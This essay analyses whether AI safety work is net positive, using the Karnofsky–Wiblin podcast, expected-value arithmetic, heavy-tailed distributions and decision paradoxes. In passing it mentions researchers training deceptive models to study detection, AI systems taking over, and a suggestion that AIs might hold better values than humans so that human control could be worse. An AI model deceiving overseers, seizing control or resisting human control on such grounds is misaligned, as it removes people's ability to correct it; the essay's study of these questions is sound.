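# Probability of Net Benefit versus Expected Value in Judging AI Safety Work

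## What does it mean to call AI safety work "probably net positive"?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. It includes technical research, work on law and policy, and jobs inside the companies that build the systems. This work is *net positive* if it leaves the world better than it would have been without it, all effects counted. People in the field sometimes estimate the probability that their own work is net positive, and some of the estimates are barely above 50%. Several of the people who give such low estimates have devoted their careers to the work, even though those odds sound like a poor reason to do so.

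Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and works at the AI company Anthropic. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July 2025, the host Rob Wiblin asked him whether people on well-defined safety projects could be reasonably confident of doing good. Wiblin suggested that such a project might be 60% likely to be positive and 40% likely to be "neutral or harmful", or that the odds might still be closer to 51/49. Karnofsky replied that anyone who is trying to improve the next several billion years and feels confident of succeeding is wrong to feel confident.

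Wiblin then granted that 51/49 sounded more realistic over a billion years, but he thought 60/40 was about right if people looked back in 20, 30 or 50 years on today's attempts to improve alignment and security. He added that by far the most likely result was that almost none of this work would matter in the end. Karnofsky said he would probably accept something like 60/40 for work of small enough scope, but that most people who go into AI are after something larger. He put the odds for that larger aim at "worse than 51/49", barely above even. In the same answer, he called AI safety high impact and said he was excited to work in it.

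The two men disagree less than their figures of 60 and 51 suggest, because they are mostly estimating the probability of different things. They still differ partly over which time horizon should guide the choice of work, and partly because Karnofsky suspects that people always overestimate how reliably good their actions are.

### Help, harm and no effect

Wiblin's remark that most work won't matter changes what the 60 means. A project can turn out in three ways: it helps, it does harm, or it makes no difference that matters. The *sign probability* is the chance that its total effect is positive ("sign" as in plus or minus). The *conditional sign probability* is the chance that the effect is positive, counting only the cases where the project makes a difference that matters.

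A hypothetical project has a 6% chance of helping, a 4% chance of doing harm and a 90% chance of changing nothing. Its sign probability is 6%. Of a hundred such projects, ten would have an effect and six of those ten would help, so the conditional sign probability is 60%. Someone could truthfully call the project "6% likely to be net positive", which sounds hopeless, or "60% likely to be net positive if it matters", which sounds rather good.

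Neither percentage measures *magnitude*, meaning how large the benefit or harm would be. *Expected value* combines probability and magnitude by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. 80,000 Hours' *Expected value* gives the example of a rescue effort with a 10% chance of saving 100 people. Its expected value is ten lives, the same as an effort with a 20% chance of saving 50.

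Suppose that the invented project would do 1,000 units of good if it helped and 1,000 units of damage if it harmed. The unit could be lives or anything else, so long as it is the same on both sides. Then

0.06 × 1,000 − 0.04 × 1,000 + 0.90 × 0 = 60 − 40 = +20.

The +20 is the average over many gambles of this kind. The project itself will yield +1,000, −1,000 or, most likely, nothing. In principle, the average is the number to compare with other uses of the same time and money, but 80,000 Hours warns that explicit estimates of this sort can go badly wrong in practice.

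Wiblin used "60/40" in both senses within a few minutes. His opening question contrasted "positive" with "neutral or harmful", so the 60% was the ordinary probability that the work is positive. His later remark covered only work that has an impact, so that 60% was conditional on the work having one. The table compares the invented project, A, with two others that someone might also describe as 60/40. Every gain or loss in the table is 1,000 units.

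| Project | Helps | Changes nothing | Harms | Sign probability | Conditional sign probability | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 90% | 4% | 6% | 60% | +20 |
| B | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 60% | +200 |
| C | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% | +600 |

Project C cannot do harm and has thirty times the expected value of project A. Wiblin's first wording fits B, C and everything in between, while his second fits A and B.

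This slippage also happens in print. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) opens with the claim that Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. The paper marks this as a paraphrase and gives his words in a footnote. If nine-tenths of safety work changes nothing, a 51/49 split between help and harm in the remaining tenth implies a 4.9% chance of harm. Karnofsky gave no figure for the no-effect cases. There may be few of them over billions of years, since even a small disturbance has so long to spread, and in that case 49% would be about right. But that is an extra assumption, and readers can't learn of it from the paraphrase alone.

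### Better than what?

Work is net positive if it leaves the world better than the *counterfactual baseline*, which is what would have happened without the work. Karnofsky's example is alignment research, or research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In a typical project, researchers deliberately train a deceptive model so they can study how to detect deception. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading developers have yet to find a clear method for training models that reliably pursue intended goals.

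Karnofsky imagines an alignment technique that gets people excited, so they try it instead of another approach, and it fails. The research did tremendous harm if the other approach would have worked, but little or none if that approach would have failed too. The research is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the research alone whether it was net positive.

The choice of baseline matters even more for a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable AI models of its time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Some people who fear advanced AI work at such companies because they think a careful developer can improve how the others behave. Critics answer that one more competitor speeds everyone up. The dispute continues. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people have signed a statement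 about Anthropic's risk-taking, which appeared the day before the company's stock-market launch in November 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement.

Wiblin asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped out. Karnofsky expected AI progress to slow somewhat, mainly because fewer people would be working on it. He thought the slowdown would be slight even if everyone who shares his fears left the industry, and that the remaining companies would quickly take the investment and much of the talent. All else equal, he would prefer slower progress, but he thought such an exit would be bad on balance.

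So his baseline is a race that continues without the careful people in it. Someone who compares Anthropic with a world where the leading developers had all agreed to slow down could accept every fact about the company and still conclude that it is net negative. Karnofsky rejects that comparison because he thinks too many developers want to race. He may be right, but he isn't a neutral judge, because his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in its success. The baseline is the part of the argument that most needs checking by someone without such a stake.

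In the same interview, Karnofsky also gives roughly 50/50 odds that the arrival of human-level AI goes well even if humanity stays reckless. That forecast about the world is separate from a sign probability, which concerns the difference a piece of work makes to the world. A project that could never do harm, and that turned failure into success in one case out of a thousand, would have a conditional sign probability of 100% but would move the forecast only from 50% to 50.1%.

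### Whose work, whose values, how long?

Karnofsky applies his 51% figure to one person choosing projects and, at one point, to the total effect of his own life's work. Wiblin found it harsh for the whole field, and asked whether doubling the number of people on every kind of safety work would really be only 51% likely to improve things. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would probably be better than that. When many people work on safety, their individual errors partly cancel out, but less so if they tend to make the same mistakes.

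The figure for the field can therefore be much higher than the figure for each person in it. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, gives "maybe 60%" that AI safety has been net positive so far, but says he holds this number with very low resilience, meaning that a new argument could easily change it. Wiblin's figure looks similar, but it is for particular kinds of current research as people might see them decades later, while Schmied's covers everything the field has done up to now. Neither number measures *marginal impact*, the difference made by one more person, grant or project. A field can have done a lot of good even if the next project does harm, and the reverse is also possible.

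Whether safety work is net positive also depends on what counts as better. Karnofsky raises the possibility that AI systems might have turned out to have better values than people, in which case techniques for keeping them under human control would have made the future worse. He also suggests that a human who seized power might be more likely than an AI to inflict suffering deliberately. More data about how AI systems behave would not settle either worry, because both depend on what is good.

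In a reply to Schmied's post, a reader, Jamie Harris, raised a plainer case. If AI proves safe and very useful, safety work may have delayed the benefits. Schmied answered that the delay was not important from a longtermist perspective, which gives overriding weight to effects on the very long-run future. To someone who cares mainly about people alive today, a delay in new medicines is a harm, and possibly a large one. That person and a longtermist could agree about everything that happened, yet one could judge the work net negative and the other net positive.

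The long time horizon is the biggest reason the odds come out near even, and Karnofsky notes that it has this effect on nearly any good deed. He says that even handing out bed nets against malaria looks very close to 50/50 once one counts the effects on all future generations. (He does think AI has an additional problem, since for almost anything one tries to do, some coalition is trying to do the opposite.) The bed net comparison weakens "51/49" as a criticism of AI safety in particular. Anyone who gives up safety work because its billion-year odds are near even has the same reason to give up on bed nets, which most of their funders judge by how many children they save from malaria.

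### How near-even odds can go with high impact

At the end of the interview, Karnofsky described the work on offer as "51/49 on maybe the most important thing that will ever happen to humanity". He can call the work high impact without contradicting himself because the second half of that description is a claim about magnitude.

Suppose AI safety work that matters would do either good or harm of the same size. Its expected value is then the chance that it matters, times the size of the effect, times the probability of good minus the probability of harm if it does matter. That difference is 20 percentage points at Wiblin's 60/40 and 2 at Karnofsky's 51/49, so Karnofsky's odds give a tenth of the expected value if the other two factors stay the same.

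But nobody thinks the size stays the same. Suppose a second invented project has the same 10% chance of mattering as project A, but with odds of 51/49 if it matters and a gain or loss of 1,000,000 units instead of 1,000. Its expected value is 0.10 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = +2,000, a hundred times that of project A at 60/40. One reader of the post by Brinkman and colleagues equated odds close to 50% with being "neutral in expectation". With equal gains and losses, that is true only at exactly 50%, and when the stakes are large, even a small lead can produce a large expected value.

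The arithmetic is just as sensitive in the other direction. Karnofsky said *worse* than 51/49. If the odds are 50.1 to 49.9, the second project's expected value falls from +2,000 to +200, and no one can tell 51% from 50.1% by introspection. Karnofsky also says that uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms partly offsets the size of its hoped-for impact. This is his main reason for doubting that AI work beats other causes by orders of magnitude in expectation.

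The probability and the magnitude also have to come from the same horizon. For the second project, combining the 60% from the fifty-year view with the stakes of the billion-year view gives 0.10 × 0.20 × 1,000,000 = +20,000, ten times what the billion-year odds support. A person who prefers the 60/40 odds has to count only what the work might achieve within a few decades.

All of these calculations assume that the benefit from success would equal the harm from failure. If the two differ, the break-even probability (the conditional sign probability at which expected value is zero) is not 50%.

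## Why can the chance of doing good and the expected value point in opposite directions?

Suppose a piece of work will either do G units of good or do L units of harm. Let p be its conditional sign probability, so that the chance of harm is 1 − p. The expected value is then

pG − (1 − p)L.

The work breaks even when pG = (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(G + L) = L, so

break-even probability = L / (G + L).

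If the gain and loss are equal, the expected value is positive only when p, the chance of doing good, exceeds 50%. If the loss is three times the gain, p must exceed 3/(1 + 3), or 75%. If the gain is three times the loss, p must exceed 1/(3 + 1), or 25%.

Most work has more than two possible results, but the formula still holds if G is the average gain when the work helps and L is the average loss when it harms. A chance that the work has no effect shrinks the expected value but doesn't change the break-even probability.

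### Probably good, bad on average

Imagine a team that has built a test for deceptive AI models and is deciding whether to publish it. The team sees a 60% chance that publishing does 100 units of good. It also sees a 40% chance that developers will trust the test too much, which would do 300 units of harm. The expected value is

0.60 × 100 − 0.40 × 300 = 60 − 120 = −60.

Publishing will probably do good, but on average it does harm. Another team wants to try an unusual research idea that would do 300 units of good if it worked. The team gives the idea a 40% chance and thinks that failure would waste 100 units' worth of other people's effort. Here the expected value is

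0.40 × 300 − 0.60 × 100 = 120 − 60 = +60.

This idea will probably do harm, yet it is worth more on average than doing nothing.

Financial traders know the same reversal well. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) retells a story about a trader who says the market will probably go up but has bet on a fall, which angers his manager when he finds out. The trader expects a small rise most of the time and occasionally a very large fall. In an invented example, the market has an 80% chance of rising 1% and a 20% chance of falling 10%. The average change is −1.2%, so the bet on a fall makes money on average even though it usually loses.

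Doctors face a similar calculation when they must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic solution. If B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). This threshold equals H/(B + H), the break-even formula. When the benefit is three times the harm, the threshold is 25%, so a doctor should treat a patient who has a 30% chance of being sick, even though seven in ten such patients don't need the treatment.

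Djulbegovic and colleagues say doctors have made little use of the model, partly because its thresholds look implausible compared with what doctors do in practice. One explanation they offer is that people apply the model where it doesn't fit. The formula holds only if the benefit and the harm stay the same whatever the probability is. With recurrent blood clots, a new clot both defines the disease and is the outcome the treatment should prevent, so an analyst can easily count it twice.

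People who judge AI safety work can count the severity of a possible harm twice. Someone might lower their estimate of a project's chance of doing good from 60% to 50% because the possible harm is severe, and then multiply the chance of harm by a large loss, L, for the same reason. Severity should affect only L, and the probability should change only if harm has become more likely.

### How much near-even odds take away

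When the gain and the loss are the same size, that size is the stake, S, and the expected value simplifies to

pS − (1 − p)S = S(2p − 1).

When the possible gain and loss are equal in size, the expected value is the stake multiplied by 2p − 1. At 51% this factor is 2%, so a project matches a sure benefit only if its stake is 50 times as large. The last column of the table allows the gain and loss to differ. It shows the largest loss possible per unit of gain without making the expected value negative, which is p / (1 − p).

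| Conditional sign probability | Share of the stake kept | Stake that matches a sure benefit of 1 | Largest bearable loss per unit of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 0.2% | 500 | 1.004 |
| 51% | 2% | 50 | 1.04 |
| 60% | 20% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 80% | 1.25 | 9 |

These figures allow a test of Karnofsky's remark that uncertainty about the sign of the impact partly offsets its size. Suppose the invented AI safety project is now certain to do either a million units of good or a million units of harm, while a project in another field is certain to do one unit of good. The two would have the same expected value only if the AI project's chance of doing good fell to 50.00005%.

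If gains and losses are equal, then, "partly" is right whenever the stake is large enough. How large it must be depends on the odds, and Karnofsky gives no lower limit for them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that the more people learn, the closer the figure will get to "50+ε%", where ε is a very small number. If a project's ambitions grow tenfold and its lead over 50% shrinks to a tenth, the two changes cancel out and the expected value stays the same.

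Whether AI work has the lower expected value also depends on what it is compared with. Karnofsky suggested that people who want a smaller but robustly positive impact should perhaps work on farm animal welfare or global poverty. But global poverty work has clearly favorable odds only over a short horizon, because he also puts the chance that bed nets do net good across all future generations close to 50/50. Over that longer horizon, the possible good and harm mostly cancel out for both global poverty and AI work. AI work then has the lower expected value only if its odds are so much closer to even that they outweigh its larger stakes.

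At a 51% chance of doing good, a loss only about 4% larger than the gain cancels the expected value, as the last column of the table shows. If the million-unit project did 1.1 million units of harm when it failed, its expected value at 51% would be 510,000 − 539,000 = −29,000. To rule out a negative expected value, a person would have to know the relative sizes of the gain and the loss very precisely, and nobody does for work meant to affect billions of years.

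Splitting the expected value into two parts shows why the sizes matter so much here:

pG − (1 − p)L = (2p − 1) × (G + L)/2 + (G − L)/2.

Expected value is the sum of two parts. The first is the probability of good minus the probability of harm, multiplied by the average of the gain and the loss. The second is the gain minus the loss, divided by two, which doesn't depend on the odds. When the odds are close to even, the first part is tiny compared with the stakes, so even a modest difference in size between the gain and the loss decides whether the expected value is positive or negative. At exactly 50%, a gain 10% larger than the loss gives an expected value of 5% of the loss, while moving from 50% to 51% with equal sizes adds only 2%. Estimating the sizes is therefore usually more useful than trying to decide between 50% and 51%.

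### When effects follow a bell curve

Many projects could have a whole range of effects, from very bad to very good. If those effects follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), two numbers describe them: the mean, which is the expected value, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread. The sign probability is the share of the curve that lies above zero. It depends only on how many standard deviations the mean is from zero, so

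mean = standard deviation × normal quantile of p.

The normal quantile of p is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a share p of the area to its left. It is about 0.025 for 51% and 0.25 for 60%. A project with a 51% chance of doing good therefore has an expected value of about 0.025 standard deviations, a tenth that of a project with a 60% chance and the same spread.

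The discount is a little smaller with a bell curve than with a fixed stake, because moving the curve to the right makes a gain more likely and also makes the average gain larger than the average loss. At a 51% chance of a gain, the average gain is about 2% larger than the average loss, and the expected value is about 3% of the average size of the effect, instead of 2% with a fixed stake.

With a bell curve, the chance of doing good can be near 50% either because the mean is small or because the spread is wide. In an essay on how much charities differ in cost-effectiveness, Brian Tomasik points out that every independent side effect adds to the uncertainty about a charity's total effect. If the side effects are equally uncertain, the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of their number.

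Suppose a project's effect has a mean of +1 unit and a standard deviation of 4. The mean is a quarter of the standard deviation, so the sign probability is 60%. The team then realises that it has overlooked 99 independent side effects, each as uncertain as the original effect and zero on average. The total now has a standard deviation of 4 × √100 = 40, so the sign probability falls to 51%, but the expected value is still +1.

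If the stakes were fixed, the fall from 60% to 51% in the chance of doing good would cut the expected value by nine-tenths. Here the expected value stays the same, because the side effects also make the typical outcome ten times larger. Tomasik accepts that someone who must make an irrevocable choice now, and has done the calculation properly, should go by expected value whatever the variance.

Two of Karnofsky's reasons for near-even odds affect the expected value differently. He worries about AI systems taking over and about the wrong people taking over, and he says that reducing one danger can increase the other. Where that happens, the harm partly cancels the benefit and lowers the expected value. He also says that he keeps having new thoughts about whether a given piece of work is good or bad. If those thoughts are equally likely to raise or lower his estimate of the work's value, and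 by the same amount, they bring the odds closer to even without lowering the expected value. So readers can't tell from a figure of 51% how much of the hoped-for impact is left.

The assumption that overlooked effects average out to zero is a strong one, though. A team whose past surprises were mostly bad can't justify it, and should lower its estimate of the mean as well as widen the spread.

### When the more probable benefit is also the larger one

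The chance of doing good ranks projects in the same order as expected value when their effects have the same spread and the same symmetric shape. Their probability distributions then differ only in their means, so the project with the higher mean also has more of its distribution above zero. A funder choosing between two studies with similar potential gains and losses can reasonably pick the one more likely to do good.

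When outcomes follow bell curves with different spreads, the project more likely to do good can have the lower expected value. A modest project with a standard deviation of 1 and a 60% chance of doing net good has an expected value of 0.25. An ambitious one with a standard deviation of 100 and a 51% chance has an expected value of 2.5, ten times as high. Probability and expected value can diverge much more when distributions are lopsided. Taleb suspects that psychologists came to treat probabilities as a stand-in for payoffs because the difference between the two can be marginal under bell curves.

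One way round this might be to stop comparing each project with doing nothing, and to ask which of two projects will probably turn out better. For bell curves, that works. *Probabilistic Fair Ordering of Events* (2026) gives the chance that one independent normal quantity exceeds another as

Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. The result exceeds one half exactly when A has the higher mean, whatever the spreads are. The ambitious project is therefore the likelier of the two to turn out better, though only by 50.9% to 49.1%. *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* (2023) extends the rule to all independent quantities with symmetric distributions.

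Without symmetry, the rule can fail badly. In an example from *Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables* (2021), a gambler can take a certain 999 points or toss a biased coin that gives 1,000 points with 60% probability and nothing otherwise. The toss will probably give more, but it averages only 600 points. Choosing it over the certain 999 means either gaining 1 point or losing 999, so the toss would need a 99.9% chance of winning to break even.

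### Choosing in a circle

Picking whichever option is probably better has a stranger defect when there are three or more options. Suppose AI could develop in three equally likely ways, and a grantmaker has three proposals that would do different amounts of good in each.

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Grant B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
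| Grant C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A does more good than B in futures 1 and 2, B does more than C in futures 1 and 3, and C does more than A in futures 2 and 3. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of two-thirds. Although the three grants have the same expected value, which one gets the money depends on the order of the meeting's agenda. If the grantmaker compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, C gets the money. If the grantmaker starts with B and C, A gets it.

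The circle remains even when one grant is far better than the others. If B did 3,000 units of good in future 3 instead of 3, its expected value would rise to 1,001, but A would still have a two-thirds chance of doing more good than B. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, trace the problem to the rule's failure to give larger differences more weight.

The circle can also arise when the options don't share the same three futures. Butler and Pogrebna describe three statistically independent investment portfolios, each with an average payoff of $3 million. One pays $4 million with a probability of two-thirds and otherwise $1 million, another pays $3 million for certain, and the last pays $5 million with a probability of one-third and otherwise $2 million. The $4 million gamble beats the sure $3 million two times in three, and the sure $3 million beats the $5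 million gamble just as often. Yet the $5 million gamble beats the $4 million gamble five times in nine. The mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybula described this kind of paradox in 1959.

*The voting paradox … with a single voter* (Butler and Blavatskyy, 2019) concludes that choosing in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, can be justified. This is reasonable in the portfolio example, where a fund manager has promised a reward to the broker whose portfolio does best, so the broker has no reason to care about the margin. AI safety has no such prize, and a grant that prevents a catastrophe is worth more than one that does slightly better than its rival. A rule that ignores this difference leaves out most of what a funder wants to know.

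People do sometimes choose in circles, though probably for reasons other than picking the probable winner. Butler and Pogrebna had 100 students choose between pairs of lotteries drawn from 11 sets of three. On one set, about 60% chose in a circle. But the most common circle ran opposite to the one that picking the probable winner would produce.

The circle matters for claims about net benefit because a project is often judged against another project that would have been funded instead. If B gets the money whenever A does not, A has a 67% chance of being net positive. The same is true of B if the money would otherwise go to C, and of C if it would otherwise go to A. Three grantmakers could each truthfully claim a 67% chance of doing better than the alternative, even though the three grants are equally good on average.

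## What happens when rare extreme outcomes carry most of the value?

When outcomes follow a bell curve, the average outcome is also a typical one, because half of all outcomes fall on each side of it. The outcomes of safety work may be much more lopsided. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if rare extreme outcomes contribute a large share of its average, and the average can then be far from what usually happens.

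The lognormal distribution is a common example. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, so it is as likely to be at least ten times the median as to be at most a tenth of it. If s is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then

mean = median × e^(s²/2).

With a median of 1, the mean is 1.65 if s is 1 and 7.39 if s is 2. Half of the outcomes are below 1 in both cases, but when s is 2, a few very large outcomes pull the mean up so far that about 84% of outcomes fall below it. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) describes a very similar case, in which 85% of observations are below the mean and half of all observations are below 13% of the mean.

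Suppose a project's net effect is its benefit minus its harm, and the two are independent and lognormal, each with a median of 1. Either is equally likely to be larger, so the probability of net benefit is exactly 50%. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 2 for the benefit and 1 for the harm, the expected value is 7.39 − 1.65 = +5.74. If those standard deviations are swapped, the expected value is −5.74, but the probability of net benefit is still 50%.

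The team now improves the second version of the project until it has a 60% chance of doing net good. The difference between the logarithms of benefit and harm has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24, and the 60th percentile of the standard normal distribution is 0.253, so the median benefit has to rise to e^(0.253 × 2.24) = 1.76. The mean benefit rises to 2.91, but the mean harm is still 7.39, so the expected value is about −4.5 even though the project will probably do net good.

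| Median benefit | s for benefit | s for harm | Sign probability | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | +5.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | −5.7 |
| 1.76 | 1 | 2 | 60% | −4.5 |
| 4.48 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 0 |

When harms have the heavier tail, the project must have a 75% chance of doing good to break even. The worst 5% of harms account for about 64% of the mean harm, so the result depends mostly on cases the team will probably never see.

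### Does harm have a heavy tail too?

Funders who back long shots often reason that one great success can make up for many failures. This reasoning works if a failure loses little more than the grant. *Counterproductive Altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea, 2020) argues that the usual reasons for expecting a few enormous successes are also reasons for expecting a few enormous harms.

One of their arguments starts from the fact that analysts estimate a charity's effectiveness by multiplying many independent factors. Such products tend to be lognormal or even more spread out. The influence of a new safety technique, for instance, might depend on how many developers hear of it, what share of them adopt it and how many systems they use it on. Multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative one, so this argument doesn't show that any project does harm. But if the technique makes systems less safe,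 wide adoption multiplies the damage just as it would have multiplied the benefit.

Kokotajlo and Oprea's crowding-out argument gives a reason to expect harm. Someone who takes on an important problem may keep away a more competent person who would have solved it, and the loss is then as large as the success would have been. They say the chance of this is perhaps smaller than the chance that the goal would have been reached anyway. The argument supports a loss about as large as the gain, but not a heavier tail of harm like the one in the last three rows of the table. Supporting a heavier tail would take evidence about a particular kind of harm.

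A single disaster can outweigh many modest successes, even without a heavier tail overall. Kokotajlo and Oprea point out that a class of projects can be net negative even if almost all of its members are positive. If 99 projects each do 1 unit of good and one does 300 units of harm, the average is about −2. They therefore reject the philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion that the value of the best member of a class closely approximates the value of the class.

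### What a track record leaves out

The Pareto distribution can have a much heavier tail than the lognormal distributions above. If the smallest possible outcome is 1, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x^α. A lower exponent α means a heavier tail. When α is 1.1, the median is about 1.9 and the mean, α/(α − 1), is 11. About 93% of cases are below the mean. The top 1% of cases contribute about two-thirds of the mean, and the top 0.1% contribute more than half.

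Suppose a funder looks back at 100 grants whose harms follow this distribution. There is a 90% chance that none of them belongs to the worst 0.1%. Without such a case, the expected average harm in the record is about 5, less than half the true figure, so the funder concludes that the work is much safer than it is. If the same distribution described benefits, the funder would underrate the work for the same reason. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the related result that samples on average understate the largest cases' share of the total, and that for very heavy tails this bias remains large even in very large samples.

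Collecting more cases makes an average more reliable only very slowly. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* estimates that, with a tail exponent of about 1.13, it takes 10^14 observations to match the reliability of an average of 30 observations from a bell curve. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) gives a figure of more than 10^9 additional observations for an exponent of about 1.14. These figures are far apart, but no grantmaker will ever have that many grants by either estimate.

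Frequencies are far easier to estimate than averages. If 60 of the 100 grants did more good than harm, the funder can put the chance for the next similar grant at 60%, give or take about 10 percentage points. This assumes someone can tell whether each grant helped, which is hard in AI safety. Even then, the funder could know the probability of net benefit fairly well and have almost no idea of the expected value.

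### When there is no average to estimate

A distribution with an even heavier tail can have an infinite mean. If we divide the Pareto outcomes into bands from 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on, then with an exponent of 1.1, each band adds about 79% as much to the mean as the band before it, so the total stays finite. With an exponent of 1, outcomes ten times as large are exactly ten times as rare. Each of the infinitely many bands then adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite. If benefit and harm both have infinite means, their difference is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

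Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, devised a game that has this problem although every possible payoff is finite. In the Pasadena game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2^n/n when n is odd and loses 2^n/n when n is even. The first four payoffs are +2, −2, +2⅔ and −4, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

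1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Added in this order, the terms sum to about 0.69. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity, so reordering them can produce any total. To reach 100, one adds positive terms until the sum passes 100, then one negative term, then more positive terms until the sum passes 100 again, and so on. Nothing in the game makes one order the right one, so Nover and Hájek conclude that the game has no expected value, even though the player's chance of winning is exactly two-thirds.

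The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing the game at the number that the average payoff would approach over many plays. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, used a modified version of the game to argue that this number can be a very poor measure of a single play's worth. The objection matters for the long-run future because that future will happen only once.

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that real decisions may have the same problem as the Pasadena game. In Wilkinson's model, civilisation spreads to places so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each settlement may found new ones or die out. If founding is at least as likely as dying out, the total number of years that settlements exist has no finite average. Life in them might be mostly good or mostly miserable, so the outcome could be extremely good or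 extremely bad. Even a small probability that the model is right leaves every option without an expected value. Expected value theory then can't even rank two breakfast cereals as equally good when the choice makes no difference to the future.

Wilkinson thinks an extension of expected value can avoid this result. It removes the same small share of probability from the best and worst ends of the distribution, averages the rest, and finds the limit of that average as the removed share approaches zero. If good and bad futures mirror each other exactly, the limit is zero and preventing extinction has no long-run value. Otherwise, preventing extinction is good if the distribution leans towards good futures and bad if it leans towards bad ones.

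The extension has drawbacks, which Wilkinson accepts. It violates the principle that mixing two options with the same third possibility should never change which is better. It also ranks even the smallest increase in the chance of a good long future above any finite benefit to people alive now. This raises the separate question of whether tiny probabilities should count for so much.

A more conventional remedy is to set a limit on how good or bad the future can be. The mean then exists, but it depends on the limit. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, the mean is about 15 if outcomes are capped at a million and about 29 if they are capped at a trillion. An analyst who sets a higher limit for benefits than for harms can get a positive expected value from that choice alone.

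### A larger future multiplies both sides

People who work to prevent human extinction often point to how many lives are at stake. The value of their work is the change in risk multiplied by the value of what would be lost. If p is the conditional sign probability, then

expected value = value at stake × (p × reduction in risk − (1 − p) × increase in risk).

Take a project with a 51% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, a change of one in a million is worth 8,000 lives. The expected value is

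0.51 × 8,000 − 0.49 × 8,000 = +160 lives.

If the harmful change would be three times as large as the helpful one, the expected value is

0.51 × 8,000 − 0.49 × 24,000 = −7,680 lives.

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, quotes a passage in which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use 10^14 future lives as a cautious estimate. With that many lives, the +160 becomes +2 million and the −7,680 becomes −96 million. The break-even probability in the second case stays at 75%. A vast future makes it far more important to know whether the project raises or lowers the risk, but it is not evidence that the project lowers it.

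The size of the future creates an asymmetry when a project's benefits depend on it but its harms don't. If the worst a project can do is waste some salaries, its expected value rises with the number of future lives, because the salaries cost the same however long humanity lasts. But many of the harms that worry people in AI safety, such as helping companies build dangerous systems sooner, would raise the risk of extinction, so they also grow with the number of future lives.

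### What is a safety career worth?

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates the value of adding one more researcher. The estimate is meant to be sceptical, but it has no term for harm. Its main inputs are a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, a 5% relative cut in that risk for each doubling of research effort, and about 90 billion present and future lives at stake, after allowing for other causes of extinction. The model also discounts for inexperience and for the chance that someone else would have done the job.

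By this calculation, the career does as much good as donating $13.6 million to the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. At the author's figure of $4,000 per life, that is about 3,400 lives. Dividing 3,400 by 90 billion gives a reduction in risk of roughly one in 26 million. Such a career would almost certainly not affect whether a catastrophe happens, and all of its value comes from the remote chance that it prevents one.

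In May 2026 the author added a correction. The 0.75% was supposed to come from the forecasting group Samotsvety, but the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The author warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using 25% and changing nothing else would multiply both the result and any harm by 33, because the model works with relative changes in risk.

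One commenter called the possibility of net harm the biggest thing missing from the model, and said that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. The author hadn't thought of this, and suggested adding a 10% chance that safety work raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it. That would cut the career's estimated value from $13.6 million in donations to $10.9 million. If the work were 51% likely to lower the risk and 49% likely to raise it by the same amount, the value would be $272,000. If the increase were also three times as large as the reduction, the career would do as much harm as $13.1 million in donations does good.

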